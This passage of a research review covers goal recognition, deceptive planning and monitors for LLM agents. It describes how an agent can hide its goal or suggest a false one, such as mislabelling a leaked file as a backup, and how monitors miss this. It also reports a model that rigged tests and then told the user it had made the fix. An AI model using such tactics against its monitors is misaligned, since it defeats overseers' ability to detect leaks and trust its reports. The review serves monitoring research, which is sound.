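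Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge about which goals are plausible and did not use the additional actions. Its explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case, it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, reasoned better but sometimes settled on one goal too early. It once worked out the wrong final stack of ten blocks despite being given every move. Qwen often returned nothing. The models also tended to neglect goals in the middle of the list.

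Some of these failures may come from the set-up. The prompt did not state that actions could be missing, and Qwen sometimes declared a sequence impossible because of the gaps. GPT-OSS also reasoned at much greater length, producing about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. It may have done better because it worked through the moves before answering.

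The percentages also don't show how early a model could recognise a goal. The visible actions were a random selection from the whole plan, so even a 10% sample could include the last move. Measuring plan legibility would require showing the models prefixes of each plan.

### Generating plans that are easier to recognise

An agent with a model of the observer can also choose its plan to suit that observer. Persiani and Hellström's method does this with standard planners. A planner first generates up to 200 different plans for the agent's goal. For each prefix of each plan, a simulated observer calculates how much including that prefix raises the minimum plan cost for every candidate goal. The smaller the increase, the more probable the observer considers the goal. The method averages the resulting legibility over all prefixes with equal weights, subtracts a penalty γ for each action, and picks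 the plan with the highest score.

Persiani and Hellström posted the study in October 2026, but an earlier copy dates from about 2021. They tested the method on ten problems in each of nine domains, with four candidate goals per problem. These are some of their results when the observer saw everything, relative to the cheapest plan:

| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Plan length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Plan length, γ = 0.01 |
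|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32× | 1.10× | 1.26× | 1.10× |
| Ferry | 1.58× | 1.30× | 1.16× | 1.08× |
| Logistics | 3.08× | 3.21× | 1.43× | 1.17× |
| Blocks World | 2.44× | 6.24× | 1.24× | 2.54× |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× |

Without a penalty, plans in Blocks World became more than six times as long, because the agent could keep raising its score by repeating loops of actions. This resembles the robot arm's ever-wider swings. The score again came from a simulated observer, and nobody checked whether people found the longer plans clearer. In intrusion detection, the method found nothing more legible than the most efficient plan, which suggests that in some environments an agent can do little to make its goal clearer through its actions alone.

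### When the assumptions fail

Like the robot arm's formula, all these methods need a list of candidate goals, but even a complete list may not be enough. Sending the file to the authorised billing firm takes the same commands as sending it to a stranger, so comparing plan costs can't distinguish the two goals until an address appears, and then only if the observer knows whose it is.

An observer could check for missing goals by looking at P(O | G) before applying Bayes' rule. If it is tiny for every goal on the list, the agent may be pursuing some other goal, or it may just be inefficient. Suppose the billing agent reads ten irrelevant files between copying the customer file and creating the link. The probability of a leak stays at about 0.73, so the ranking of the goals doesn't change. But the observed actions now have a probability below 1 in 20,000 under either goal, just as they might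 if the real goal were missing from the list. The check would also miss a leak that follows the most efficient backup plan until its last step.

Language-model agents often retry commands and reread files, so this kind of waste is probably common. Habits are a worse problem than random waste. If an agent creates a download link for every file it handles, the formula will keep counting the links as evidence of leaks.

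The observer also has to know what each action does and what the agent believes it does. If a storage service makes links public but the agent thinks they are internal, an observer who knows the real setting may mistake a careless backup for a planned leak. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a 2025 proof that such gaps between an agent's model of the world and its environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

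Even without such gaps, somebody has to describe the actions to the planner. Blocks World needs only four kinds of action, but an agent with a command line can run almost any program. A language model might fill in the missing descriptions from general knowledge, but Gusmão and colleagues did not test this, because they supplied a complete formal description with every problem.

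## Hiding a goal and suggesting a false one

The methods for recognising goals assume that an agent takes no account of who is watching. But an agent that knows how the observer reasons can run the same calculations and choose actions that conceal its goal. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, describe a convoy taking a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An observer plans to send an assassin once the destination is clear. The convoy could take a route that suits several destinations about equally well, which leaves the observer unsure where to send the assassin. Masters and Sardina call this dissimulation, or "hiding the real". The convoy could also use simulation, or "showing the false", by heading towards a destination it does not intend to visit so that the assassin goes to the wrong place.

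Masters and Sardina call both strategies deception. But a convoy that only keeps the observer unsure of its goal has not made anyone believe something false, so its plan is strategically opaque rather than deceptive. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*. They argue that an ambiguous action is "essentially truthful" because the observer still correctly believes that the real goal is one of several.

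### Truthful and deceptive steps

At each step, the observer gives every destination a probability based on path costs, much as in Ramírez and Geffner's method. Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real destination is more probable than any other, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step on the route, after which the real destination remains the most probable until the convoy arrives.

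Counting steps is a poor way to compare the last deceptive points of different routes. One convoy might reach its last deceptive point at step 312 with 200 steps still to go, and another at step 203 with only 10 to go. The second gets much closer to its destination before revealing it. A convoy could also delay its last deceptive point indefinitely by driving in circles. Masters and Sardina therefore use path completion, which is the cost of the best route from the start to the real goal minus the cost of the best route from the current position to that goal. If the destination was 10 km away at the start and is 3 km away now, path completion is 7 km, however far the convoy has driven.

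The locations of the start and the destinations limit how late the last deceptive point can come. Suppose the real destination is a distance a from the start, a false one is a distance b from the start, and the two destinations are c apart. On the road between them, they become equally probable at a distance of (c + a − b)/2 from the real one. If both are 10 km from the start and 6 km apart, this distance is 3 km. If there are several false destinations, the smallest of these distances is the closest the convoy can get before the real destination becomes the most probable.

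Masters and Sardina compared four ways of planning such routes on 50 problems, using video-game maps with four possible goals. Going to a false goal first kept every route deceptive up to the limit, but made the routes 74% longer than the shortest ones. A search that rejected all truthful steps also kept every route deceptive up to the limit, with routes 15% longer than the shortest. They also checked shortest routes planned by a standard algorithm that didn't consider any observer. A tenth of the way to the limit, 78% of these routes were at a deceptive step, and halfway there 40% still were. An efficient agent can therefore take many "deceptive" steps without trying to deceive, because its early steps often suit another goal at least as well.

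Price and colleagues avoid this by calling an action truthful if it could begin an optimal plan from the current state to the real goal. But their definition would work badly for many language-model agents. Under it, the billing agent would be acting deceptively if it reread a file for no reason, but truthfully if it labelled a stolen copy "backup-before-migration", because a misleading name takes no extra steps.

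### Two numbers

Suppose the billing agent plans to give the records to an outsider, and an observer is considering three goals: a leak, a backup and a transfer to the billing firm. The agent takes five steps, and at the last one the observer gives the leak a probability of 0.95. What the observer believes during the first four steps depends on how the agent behaves:

- In a legible run, the agent begins by looking up the outsider's address. The observer gives the leak 0.80 and the other goals 0.10 each.
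- In an opaque run, the agent gives no clues, and the observer gives each goal one third.
- In a deceptive run, the agent labels the copy as a backup. The observer gives the backup 0.80 and the other goals 0.10 each.

The legibility score from the robot-arm research is a weighted average of the true goal's probability. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the legible run scores (14 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.95) / 15, or 0.81.

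Masters and Sardina use Shannon entropy, −Σ P(G) log₂ P(G), summed over all the goals, to measure how well an agent hides its goal. (Their printed formula omits the minus sign, which would make every value zero or negative.) Entropy is 0 bits when the observer is certain and highest when all the goals are equally probable. They measure simulation, or suggesting a false goal, by subtracting the real goal's probability from that of the most likely false goal.

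| Run | Legibility score | Entropy, steps 1–4 | False goal's lead, steps 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | 0.81 | 0.92 bits | −0.70 |
| Opaque | 0.37 | 1.58 bits | 0 |
| Deceptive | 0.16 | 0.92 bits | 0.70 |

Entropy cannot distinguish the legible run from the deceptive one, because it measures how undecided the observer is, not whether they are right. The last deceptive point cannot distinguish the opaque run from the deceptive one, since it is step 4 in both. The legibility score separates all three runs, but only because the number of goals is the same in each. If the observer in the opaque run were undecided between ten goals, the leak would have a probability of 0.10 and the run would score 0.16, the same as the deceptive run.

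The lead is a better measure, but its average can also mislead. An agent might suggest a backup on two of the first four steps and reveal the leak on the other two. Its average lead would be 0, as in the opaque run, but its entropy would be 0.92 bits. Evaluators therefore need both the entropy, which measures how undecided the observer is, and the lead, which measures which way the observer leans. They should also compare the lead with its value before the agent acted, because a reviewer who expected a backup from the beginning could produce a lead of 0.70 even if the agent did nothing to suggest one.

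A monitor watching an agent at work can calculate only the entropy, because the other measures require knowing the true goal. Low entropy means the monitor is confident about the agent's goal, but it can't tell whether the agent has informed or misled it.

### What people infer from hidden and false goals

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, tested both strategies on people. They planned three paths for a dot with two possible goals. One exaggerated its movement towards the false goal, one stayed between the goals for as long as possible, and one alternated between suggesting one goal and the other. Each of 313 people watched one path up to one of six points, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The exaggerated path misled people most, followed by the one that stayed between the goals, then the alternating one.

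Guesses about the ambiguous path were closer to an even split, as expected when viewers had little evidence for either goal. But surprisingly many viewers were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, when it was moving straight up the middle. They formed a false belief that nothing in the motion supported, even though the path was opaque according to the model. A test that recorded only whether guesses were correct would not have distinguished these viewers from those who knew they were guessing.

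In *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022) give separate formulas for exaggeration and ambiguity. They tested only exaggerated paths on people, citing the earlier result that exaggeration misleads people more. Their first study recruited 320 people to watch part of a path on a small map with obstacles and two goals. People guessed the wrong goal about ten times as often with their method as with the shortest path, and twice as often as with the method of Dragan and colleagues.

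Their second study, with 240 people and four goals, also asked each person which goal they thought was second most likely. The new method did not differ significantly from that of Dragan and colleagues on first guesses, but people who watched its paths were significantly more likely to get both guesses wrong. The second guess helps separate opacity from deception, because someone whose second guess is right still considers the real goal a serious possibility.

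The method of Savas and colleagues also has a setting for how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. An observer who expects nearly random behaviour learns nothing from any path, so no path can mislead that observer, and the agent takes the shortest one. Reviewers who are used to language-model agents repeating commands and rereading files may likewise be hard to mislead through the choice of commands alone, but a false label or report could still mislead them.

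### Several observers at once

An agent may want some observers to know its goal and others not to. Yammanuru and colleagues planned paths for an agent watched by simulated friendly and hostile observers, each of whom could see only part of the map. They defined illegibility as 1 minus legibility. This single score doesn't distinguish hiding a goal from suggesting a false one, so they also scored ambiguity and decoys separately.

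In one layout, a friendly and a hostile observer could see partly overlapping areas. A straight path had a legibility of 0.44 for both. A path that stayed out of the hostile observer's view raised legibility for the friendly observer to 0.54. A path meant to suggest a decoy was equally legible to the friendly observer and reduced legibility for the hostile one to 0.29, but its decoy score was 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the straight path. Yammanuru and colleagues attribute this to the straight path being in view longer, which means the score depends partly on how long the observer was watching.

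In another layout, the friendly observer could see everything the hostile one could, and the planner gave the hostile observer four times as much weight. The decoy score rose from 0.05 to 0.15, but legibility fell from 0.44 to 0.37 for the friendly observer and from 0.43 to 0.37 for the hostile one. In that layout, the agent could not mislead the hostile observer without also confusing the friendly one.

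A company with more than one monitor could compare the goals they infer for an agent. A false log entry might mislead a monitor that reads only the log, but it is less likely to mislead one that also sees where the data went. If the two monitors infer different goals, the company has a reason to investigate, even if neither inference is certain.

### Observers that learn

Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer who does not expect deception. This is reasonable for a single encounter, but an observer who sees the agent again can learn to expect it. Dragan and colleagues had 51 people guess which goal a dot was heading for in six encounters. Each time, they saw half the path, made their guess, and then saw where the dot went.

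In the first encounter, the exaggerated path misled everyone, while the ambiguous path misled about 40% of people. By the sixth, the ambiguous path was significantly more effective. With two goals, people who notice that a robot always suggests the wrong one can choose the other. Over all six encounters, the two strategies did not differ significantly.

A third robot misled people more than either of the other two. In the first encounter it exaggerated its motion towards the false goal, and after that it chose at random between misleading people and clearly showing its real goal. Its honest runs seem to have kept people trusting it, so they kept believing its signals even when they were false. A history of legible runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent's next run will be honest.

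*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 400 encounters between software agents and a neural network observer. The maps had five possible goals. The observer received the first 40% to 60% of each path and assigned each goal a probability. It then received the true goal and the full path to learn from, while the agent received the observer's probabilities.

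An agent that used a largely fixed, ambiguous path did well at first, but the observer learned to recognise it. Another agent adjusted its behaviour after every encounter but still became less effective, because the observer improved before it could respond. The most successful agent also revised its starting strategy every two encounters to anticipate how the observer would probably learn. It kept the observer's estimate of the real goal's probability lower than any other agent, though its paths were slightly longer. In a further test, simulated pirates chased each agent to whichever goal the observer rated most likely. They caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but caught the most successful agent least often.

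An observer who assigns the real goal a low probability may be undecided or wrong, and we can't tell which from that probability alone. Cao and colleagues trained their agent to lower that probability and to keep the observer's probabilities for all the goals close to equal, so the agent may have learned to hide its goal more than to suggest a false one.

Reviewers at a company would probably learn more slowly than this observer did, because nobody would tell them the true goal after each run, and they might never find out about a successful leak. An agent would usually be at a disadvantage too, since it would not see its monitor's probabilities. Developers who gave it those probabilities as feedback would help it hide its goal.

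### Whether deception requires intent

All these measures describe what an observer believes, but on many philosophical accounts deception also depends on what the agent was trying to do. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses an account of this kind, based on work by Ward and colleagues. Agent S deceives agent T about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
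2. T has a false belief about the claim.
3. S does not believe the claim.

For the billing agent, the claim might be that the copy is a backup, and the decision might be to leave the download link open.

To test for intent, which the first condition requires, Ward and colleagues ask whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been certain anyway. Suppose the company was going to leave the link open whatever the agent called the file. If the agent would then have used a string of digits, it chose the name "backup-before-migration" for its effect on the company. If it would have used the same name, it may only have been following a habit from its training data.

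This test needs no access to the agent's inner workings, but it depends on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The log of a single run doesn't contain that information, so no score calculated from the log alone, including a large lead for the false goal, can establish intent.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system will trade and not admit it. Its behaviour then looks deceptive, but the system did not select the false report for its effect on anyone.

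People who watch a single run can fail to recognize intentional deception. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against a robot arm whose algorithm had chosen its path to make them guess wrongly. Seven thought the robot had misled them intentionally. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for example because it needed to stretch.

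Experiments over many runs can provide better evidence. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of false report: denying trades that the model made, which lets it keep its gains, and admitting to trades that it did not make, which gains it nothing. A model that is merely inaccurate might make both errors, but one that responds to the benefit of misleading someone should favour denial. Evaluators can also change what the recipient already knows. In experiments on two families of language models, Shkolnikov found behaviour that looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism that would make it so. In other cases, the recipient's knowledge did affect the model's preference for a deceptive answer. Even this effect would not show that the model had developed the strategy independently, since the strategy could have come from the prompt or the training data.

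Oversight may not need to settle whether deception is intentional. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception by its effects, as signals from a system that lead someone to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. Shkolnikov wants stricter standards for claims about intent, but accepts that behaviour can do harm without it, and points out that even old poker programs cost gamblers money. Developers can also reduce such behaviour without answering the question of intent. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that training against a measure of listeners' false beliefs significantly reduced deception.

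This is a good argument for acting on behavioural scores during a run. If the records are about to leave the company and the reviewer wrongly believes they are going into a backup, someone should stop the transfer whatever the agent intended. But intent matters for predicting what the agent will do next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that the case for worrying about scheming depends on attributing beliefs and goals to a model, though these are hard to establish when a change of context can alter its apparent beliefs or make it play a role. A naming rule might be enough to correct a billing agent that misnames files out of habit, but an agent that wants to hide the leak could follow the rule and mislead the company in another way.

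## Data leaks built from steps that each look safe

A company that only wants to prevent leaks may be able to estimate how likely one is from what its agent has done so far, without knowing what the agent is planning. *SafetyDrift* does this for leaks that can't be detected from any single step. In its simplest example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. A monitor that judged each action separately would probably approve all three.

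The method keeps a running record of three things:

- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, on a five-level scale from none to credentials.
- Tool power is the most powerful kind of tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network.
- Reversibility is whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

Data exposure and tool power can only go up, because an agent that has read a password can't unread it. Twelve rules, applied in order, turn the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. If the confidential file counts as sensitive, the example looks like this:

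| Action | Data exposure | Tool power | Reversible | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Sensitive | Reading | Fully | Mild |
| Write the summary | Sensitive | Writing files | Fully | Mild |
| Email the summary | Sensitive | Network | No | Violated |

The email counts as a violation only because the agent had already read something sensitive. An agent that sent an email without doing so would stay at a lower level.

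### The chance of a leak within five steps

To predict violations, the researchers used a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They counted how often agents moved from one risk level to another in 285 training runs. An agent at the mild level had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to violated. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. The probability that an agent at the mild level causes a violation within two steps is therefore

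0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

Within five steps, it is 46%.

The violated level is permanent, since nobody can unsend an email. The other levels all lead towards it, so the model implies that every agent will cause a violation if it runs for long enough. This result follows from how the levels are defined, and is weak evidence about real agents, which usually finish their tasks and stop.

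The combined figures also make the mild level look more dangerous than the critical level, from which the five-step risk is only 30%, because mild states were especially common in communication tasks, where leaks were frequent, while critical states occurred in all kinds of task. The researchers therefore fitted a separate chain for each of four kinds of task. In communication tasks, the five-step risk was 85% from mild and 97% from elevated. From every level, it was 56% to 67% in data-handling tasks and below 5% in system administration and code debugging. The monitor looks up the five-step risk for the kind of task and the current risk level, and raises an alarm if that risk exceeds a threshold.

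### How much the monitor learned from the agent's actions

The researchers wrote 40 tasks, ten of each kind, and had Claude Sonnet carry them out repeatedly in a simulated environment. This produced 357 runs, of which they kept 72 for testing. In 38 of those 72, the agent caused a violation.

| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
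| The same, also shown the three latest steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Markov chain for each kind of task | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The Markov monitor raised its alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. These results seem to be strong evidence for monitoring whole trajectories instead of single steps, but the kinds of task differed enormously in how often they led to violations:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
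|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

Suppose a monitor flagged every communication and data-handling task, whatever the agent did. It would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). These figures use all 357 runs, so they aren't directly comparable with the Markov monitor's scores on the 72 test runs. But the researchers kept the proportions of task types and violations similar in the training and test sets. If the test set contained a fifth of the runs from each of those two categories, the same rule would catch 36 of its 38 violations (94.7%) and flag 4 of its 34 safe runs (11.8%), exactly matching the Markov monitor.

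This match doesn't prove the monitor ignored the agents' actions, but with any single threshold between 5% and 56%, it would never flag the two technical categories and would flag every data-handling task from the start. A version that also used the previous risk level had exactly the same detection and false-positive rates. The trajectory may still have helped with timing, because the monitor usually raised its alarm when the agent reached the mild level. A better test would be whether the monitor could distinguish the 80 data-handling runs that ended in violations from the 20 that did not.

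The comparison with the language-model judge is also uneven, since the judge wasn't given the rate at which each kind of task led to a violation. Showing it the three latest steps increased false alarms more than detections, so the experiment provides little evidence that seeing more of a trajectory helps.

Another problem is that the same rules set both the monitor's risk levels and the violation labels, regardless of what an email said. If an agent read customer records and emailed out a properly anonymised summary, the run would still be labelled a violation, and the monitor would get credit for predicting it. A language model that noticed the summary was harmless and approved it would be marked wrong.

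The rules can flag a violation even when no data has left the company. Suppose an agent sends a harmless email, reads customer records, and then permanently deletes a temporary file. Its record now shows network use, sensitive data and an irreversible action, which together count as a violation.

### Foreseeing harm from a partial plan

A benchmark can stop a monitor from relying on the kind of task by pairing trajectories for the same task. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 paired trajectories from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. In each pair, one trajectory pursues the task honestly and the other serves a hidden unethical objective. The trajectories are plans of five to ten steps that GPT-5-mini wrote, and no agent carried them out. The researchers cut off each unethical plan before its first openly unethical step, and monitors had to judge from the earlier steps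 whether one would follow.

In one plan, a professor responds to complaints about inconsistent grading by drafting a clearer rubric, having the teaching assistants practise on the same sample papers, and adding a final review in which the professor can change any grade. The hidden steps use this review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models flagged the visible part of the plan.

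The benchmark uses the F1 score, which combines the share of unethical plans that a monitor flags with the share of flagged plans that are actually unethical. A monitor that flagged every plan would score 0.667.

| Monitor | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.588 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.175–0.261 |

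Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, did worst because it missed most of the unethical plans. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3.

The models did not generally recognise the danger early. When Gemma3-27B saw only the first 40% of each prefix, its average score fell from 0.84 to 0.26. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.61 to 0.79, but the early steps contain less evidence of the hidden objective, so the rise is hard to explain as a response to that evidence. Models also did worse when each step looked more innocent on its own, which suggests they relied partly on single steps that looked suspicious, even though they could see the whole prefix.

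Some of these clues may come from the plans' wording. The researchers tried to remove phrases such as "framed as", but the grading plan still includes a step to "increase apparent transparency" and another that lets the professor "claim oversight". A real agent's list of commands would not contain such commentary, so the same models might find the list harder to judge.

False alarms would also matter more in practice, because most real trajectories are harmless. *PreAct-Bench* estimates that if 8% of plans were unethical, only 35% of Gemma3-27B's alarms would be correct. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical plans.

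### When to raise the alarm

A monitor that stopped every agent as soon as it opened customer records would prevent many leaks, but it would also block agents whose job is to report on those records. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore marks three points in each harmful trajectory: when the risk becomes visible, when the agent breaks a rule, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. For the billing agent, these might be creating the download link, sending it to an outsider, and the last step before the outsider opens it.

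A monitor can't learn when and how to intervene from a label that only marks the whole run as unsafe. Gu and colleagues instead reward the monitor for letting the agent continue until the risk is visible, asking a question while the answer could still prevent a violation, and stopping the agent after that. They also pair each unsafe trajectory they generate with a safe one that has the same goal and opening steps but differs in a single detail, such as the recipient. A monitor trained on these pairs can't do well just by learning which tasks are risky.

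Existing models are bad at this timing. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on 1,139 simulated trajectories, each with a window between the first sign of risk and the step that would cause irreversible harm. GPT-4o did best, stopping the agent within the window and naming the right kind of risk in 41% of cases. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 47% of cases and too late in fewer than 1%.

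Some of these early stops may have been reactions to words such as "transfer" or "knife". When Sun and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from stopping too early to stopping within the window in 115 trajectories. QwQ-32B, which had stopped too early about as often, made the same change in only 27. They conclude that smaller and open models depend more on keywords. But the figures could also support the opposite conclusion, because a model that had been stopping at a keyword should wait longer once the keyword is gone.

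### Harm from steps the agent leaves out

An agent can also cause harm by failing to do something. It may need a secret key for a task and leave the key exposed afterwards, or add a "remember me" option to a website without making the server reject expired sessions. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these missing safety steps unfulfilled obligations in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*. In their study of GLM-5.3 coding runs that had passed functional tests, a missing step contributed to a safety failure in 57% of the runs and a forbidden action in 30%.

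The researchers then built a benchmark from 240 real runs, half of which had no missing steps. The best of 14 existing models found 49% of the missing steps, and none gave a correct and complete list for more than 10% of the runs with missing steps. A smaller model they trained for this purpose found 58% and gave a complete list for 22% of those runs. When they gave this model's list to a coding agent that was about to finish, the share of tasks with working and secure solutions rose from 6.5% to 15.1%.

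Missing steps are harder to notice in longer trajectories. Five existing models found an average of 43% of them when at most four actions followed the action that created the earliest obligation, but only 25% when more than 16 did. The billing agent creates such an obligation at its third step, when it saves a copy of the customer file in a temporary folder. If it never deletes the copy, no later action will draw attention to the omission. *SafetyDrift*'s risk levels wouldn't reveal it either, because they depend only on what the agent has done.

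### Reading internal states

A language model that judges a trajectory first converts it into internal states, which are long lists of numbers. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found that these states can contain evidence that is missing from the model's verdict. They used 180 pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions that differed only in the description of the tool the agent used. In one pair, the agent sends a user's password to a login tool. The safe version describes the username and password fields, while the unsafe version labels them only "u" and "p".

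Three guard models gave the unsafe version of each pair a higher risk score no more often than chance. But a simple weighted sum of the same models' internal activations ranked the two versions correctly in up to 94% of pairs.

Jiao and Anderson built a detector called TACIT from this finding. It reads the internal states of a separate model as that model processes the log, so it needs no access to the agent's own states. Across six benchmarks, its best version averaged 86.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best guard model. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories.

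TACIT's average fell to 65.7 when it was tested on each benchmark after training only on the other five. The best guard averaged 61.1. Much of TACIT's advantage had therefore come from learning the patterns of particular benchmarks. It could also react to a task before the agent had done anything. In one case, a patient asked an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changed them without authorisation. TACIT's score for the patient's request alone was 0.81, above its alarm threshold of 0.5.

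If the company can access the agent's internal states, it can monitor those instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measure how far an agent's state has moved in a direction typical of harmful behaviour since the start of a run. Ordinary tool use can cause similar movement, so they first adjust the direction to exclude the main changes seen in harmless runs.

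The tests covered six models. In one set of attacks, users divided a harmful task into steps that each seemed permissible. The monitor caught every attack and flagged an average of 12% of the harmless runs. In another set, which scattered the harmful instructions among mostly harmless ones, the adjustment raised the detection rate from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

### Why predicting harm is not inferring a plan

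These monitors do not need to identify what the agent is trying to achieve. A leak can be unplanned, like the backup whose link turned out to be public, leaving no plan to leak for an observer to infer. Even a monitor that predicted every leak would therefore not show whether agents' plans were legible.

*PreAct-Bench* comes closest to testing whether monitors can infer a plan, because it records the hidden objective behind each unethical trajectory. But monitors only rate how suspicious the trajectory is. A monitor could flag the grading plan because the final review gives one person too much power, without realising that the professor wants to favour certain students. Evaluators could instead reveal the trajectory one step at a time and have the monitor choose between several possible objectives, including the honest one, after each step. To cover drift, they would also need trajectories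 that end in harm even though the agent's objective was honest.

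## OpenAI's tests of whether reasoning reveals what an agent does

A monitor that sees only the billing agent's commands has to guess what the download link is for. If the agent's chain of thought includes the words "send the link to the outsider", the monitor can read the link's purpose directly. But a model may omit such a sentence, or a monitor may miss it, so researchers need tests that measure how often the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour.

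Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a set of these tests at OpenAI and described them in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The set contains 13 evaluations with 24 environments, according to OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each test, a monitor model, usually GPT-5 Thinking, predicts something about another model's behaviour. The researchers need to know the right answer to score the prediction, but they cannot directly observe why a model did something. They therefore designed situations in which the answer follows from things they can observe.

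### A hint, a muon and an impossible task

An intervention test changes one thing in the model's input, then checks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's answer. Suppose a model answers the same four-option question many times, and half of the prompts say that a Stanford professor chose D. Without the hint, the model guesses, and picks D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 85% of the time. The monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced each answer. The researchers tell it that the model always saw the hint, even when it didn't, so the monitor has to rely on what the model wrote.

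Some of the hinted runs would have ended in D without the hint, so the researchers can't tell which D answers it caused. They know only that the hint raised the rate of D answers by 60 percentage points, to 85%. If the hint never pushes the model away from D, it must have caused at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the D answers in the hinted runs. A monitor that flags at least 71% of those answers gets the maximum detection score. In this example, the hint actually caused 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of them, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get the maximum score.

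A monitor could also flag the right number of answers but the wrong ones. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that the score is used to infer what would have happened without the hint from observed outcomes. A crude monitor might flag every run in which the model mentions the hint and picks D. To check for this, Guan and colleagues wrote examples in which the model mentions the hint but reaches the answer independently, and their monitor rarely flagged them. They also used more natural interventions, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case.

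In a process test, the model solves a problem that can be solved in only a few known ways. In one problem, a muon, a short-lived particle, travels 1,000 metres in a laboratory before it decays, and the model has to work out its speed from its lifetime of two millionths of a second. The correct answer, about 86% of the speed of light, requires special relativity, because dividing the distance by the lifetime gives 500 million metres per second, which is faster than light. Experts listed three ways to reach the answer: the invariance of the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, or time dilation combined with hyperbolic identities. A model that gives the right speed almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor succeeds if it finds evidence of at least one in the reasoning.

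In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts some feature of the result that the researchers can check. For example, they give the model a programming task with a time limit that no honest solution could meet. If the model's program passes, the model must have cheated. In one chain of thought, the model considers tampering with the clock and calls this "arguably cheating", which makes the cheating easy for the monitor to predict. In another, the model rigs the tests without mentioning it, then tells the user that it has made the fix.

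### Why process tests come closest to plan legibility

Suppose the billing agent can leak the customer file either by sending a link or by emailing the file in two parts. In an outcome-property test, a monitor would have to determine whether the agent leaked the file. In an intervention test, it might have to determine whether a message from an outsider prompted the leak. In a process test, it would have to determine how the agent leaked the file, which requires following the steps that lead to the goal. Those steps are part of the plan. The experts' list of solutions works like a plan library, and it too might omit a solution that a model finds.

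The existing process tests are much easier than inferring an agent's plan. The monitor knows that the model's goal is to solve the problem, and it reads the whole chain of thought. It gets credit for finding any valid solution, even if the model used a different one. The problems come only from mathematics and physics, and the model solves them without tools.

As with *PreAct-Bench*, evaluators could come closer to measuring plan legibility by stopping the text at several points. Here, they would ask the monitor which solution the model is going to use. Testing an agent this way would require tasks that it can complete in only a few ways.

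### How the score works

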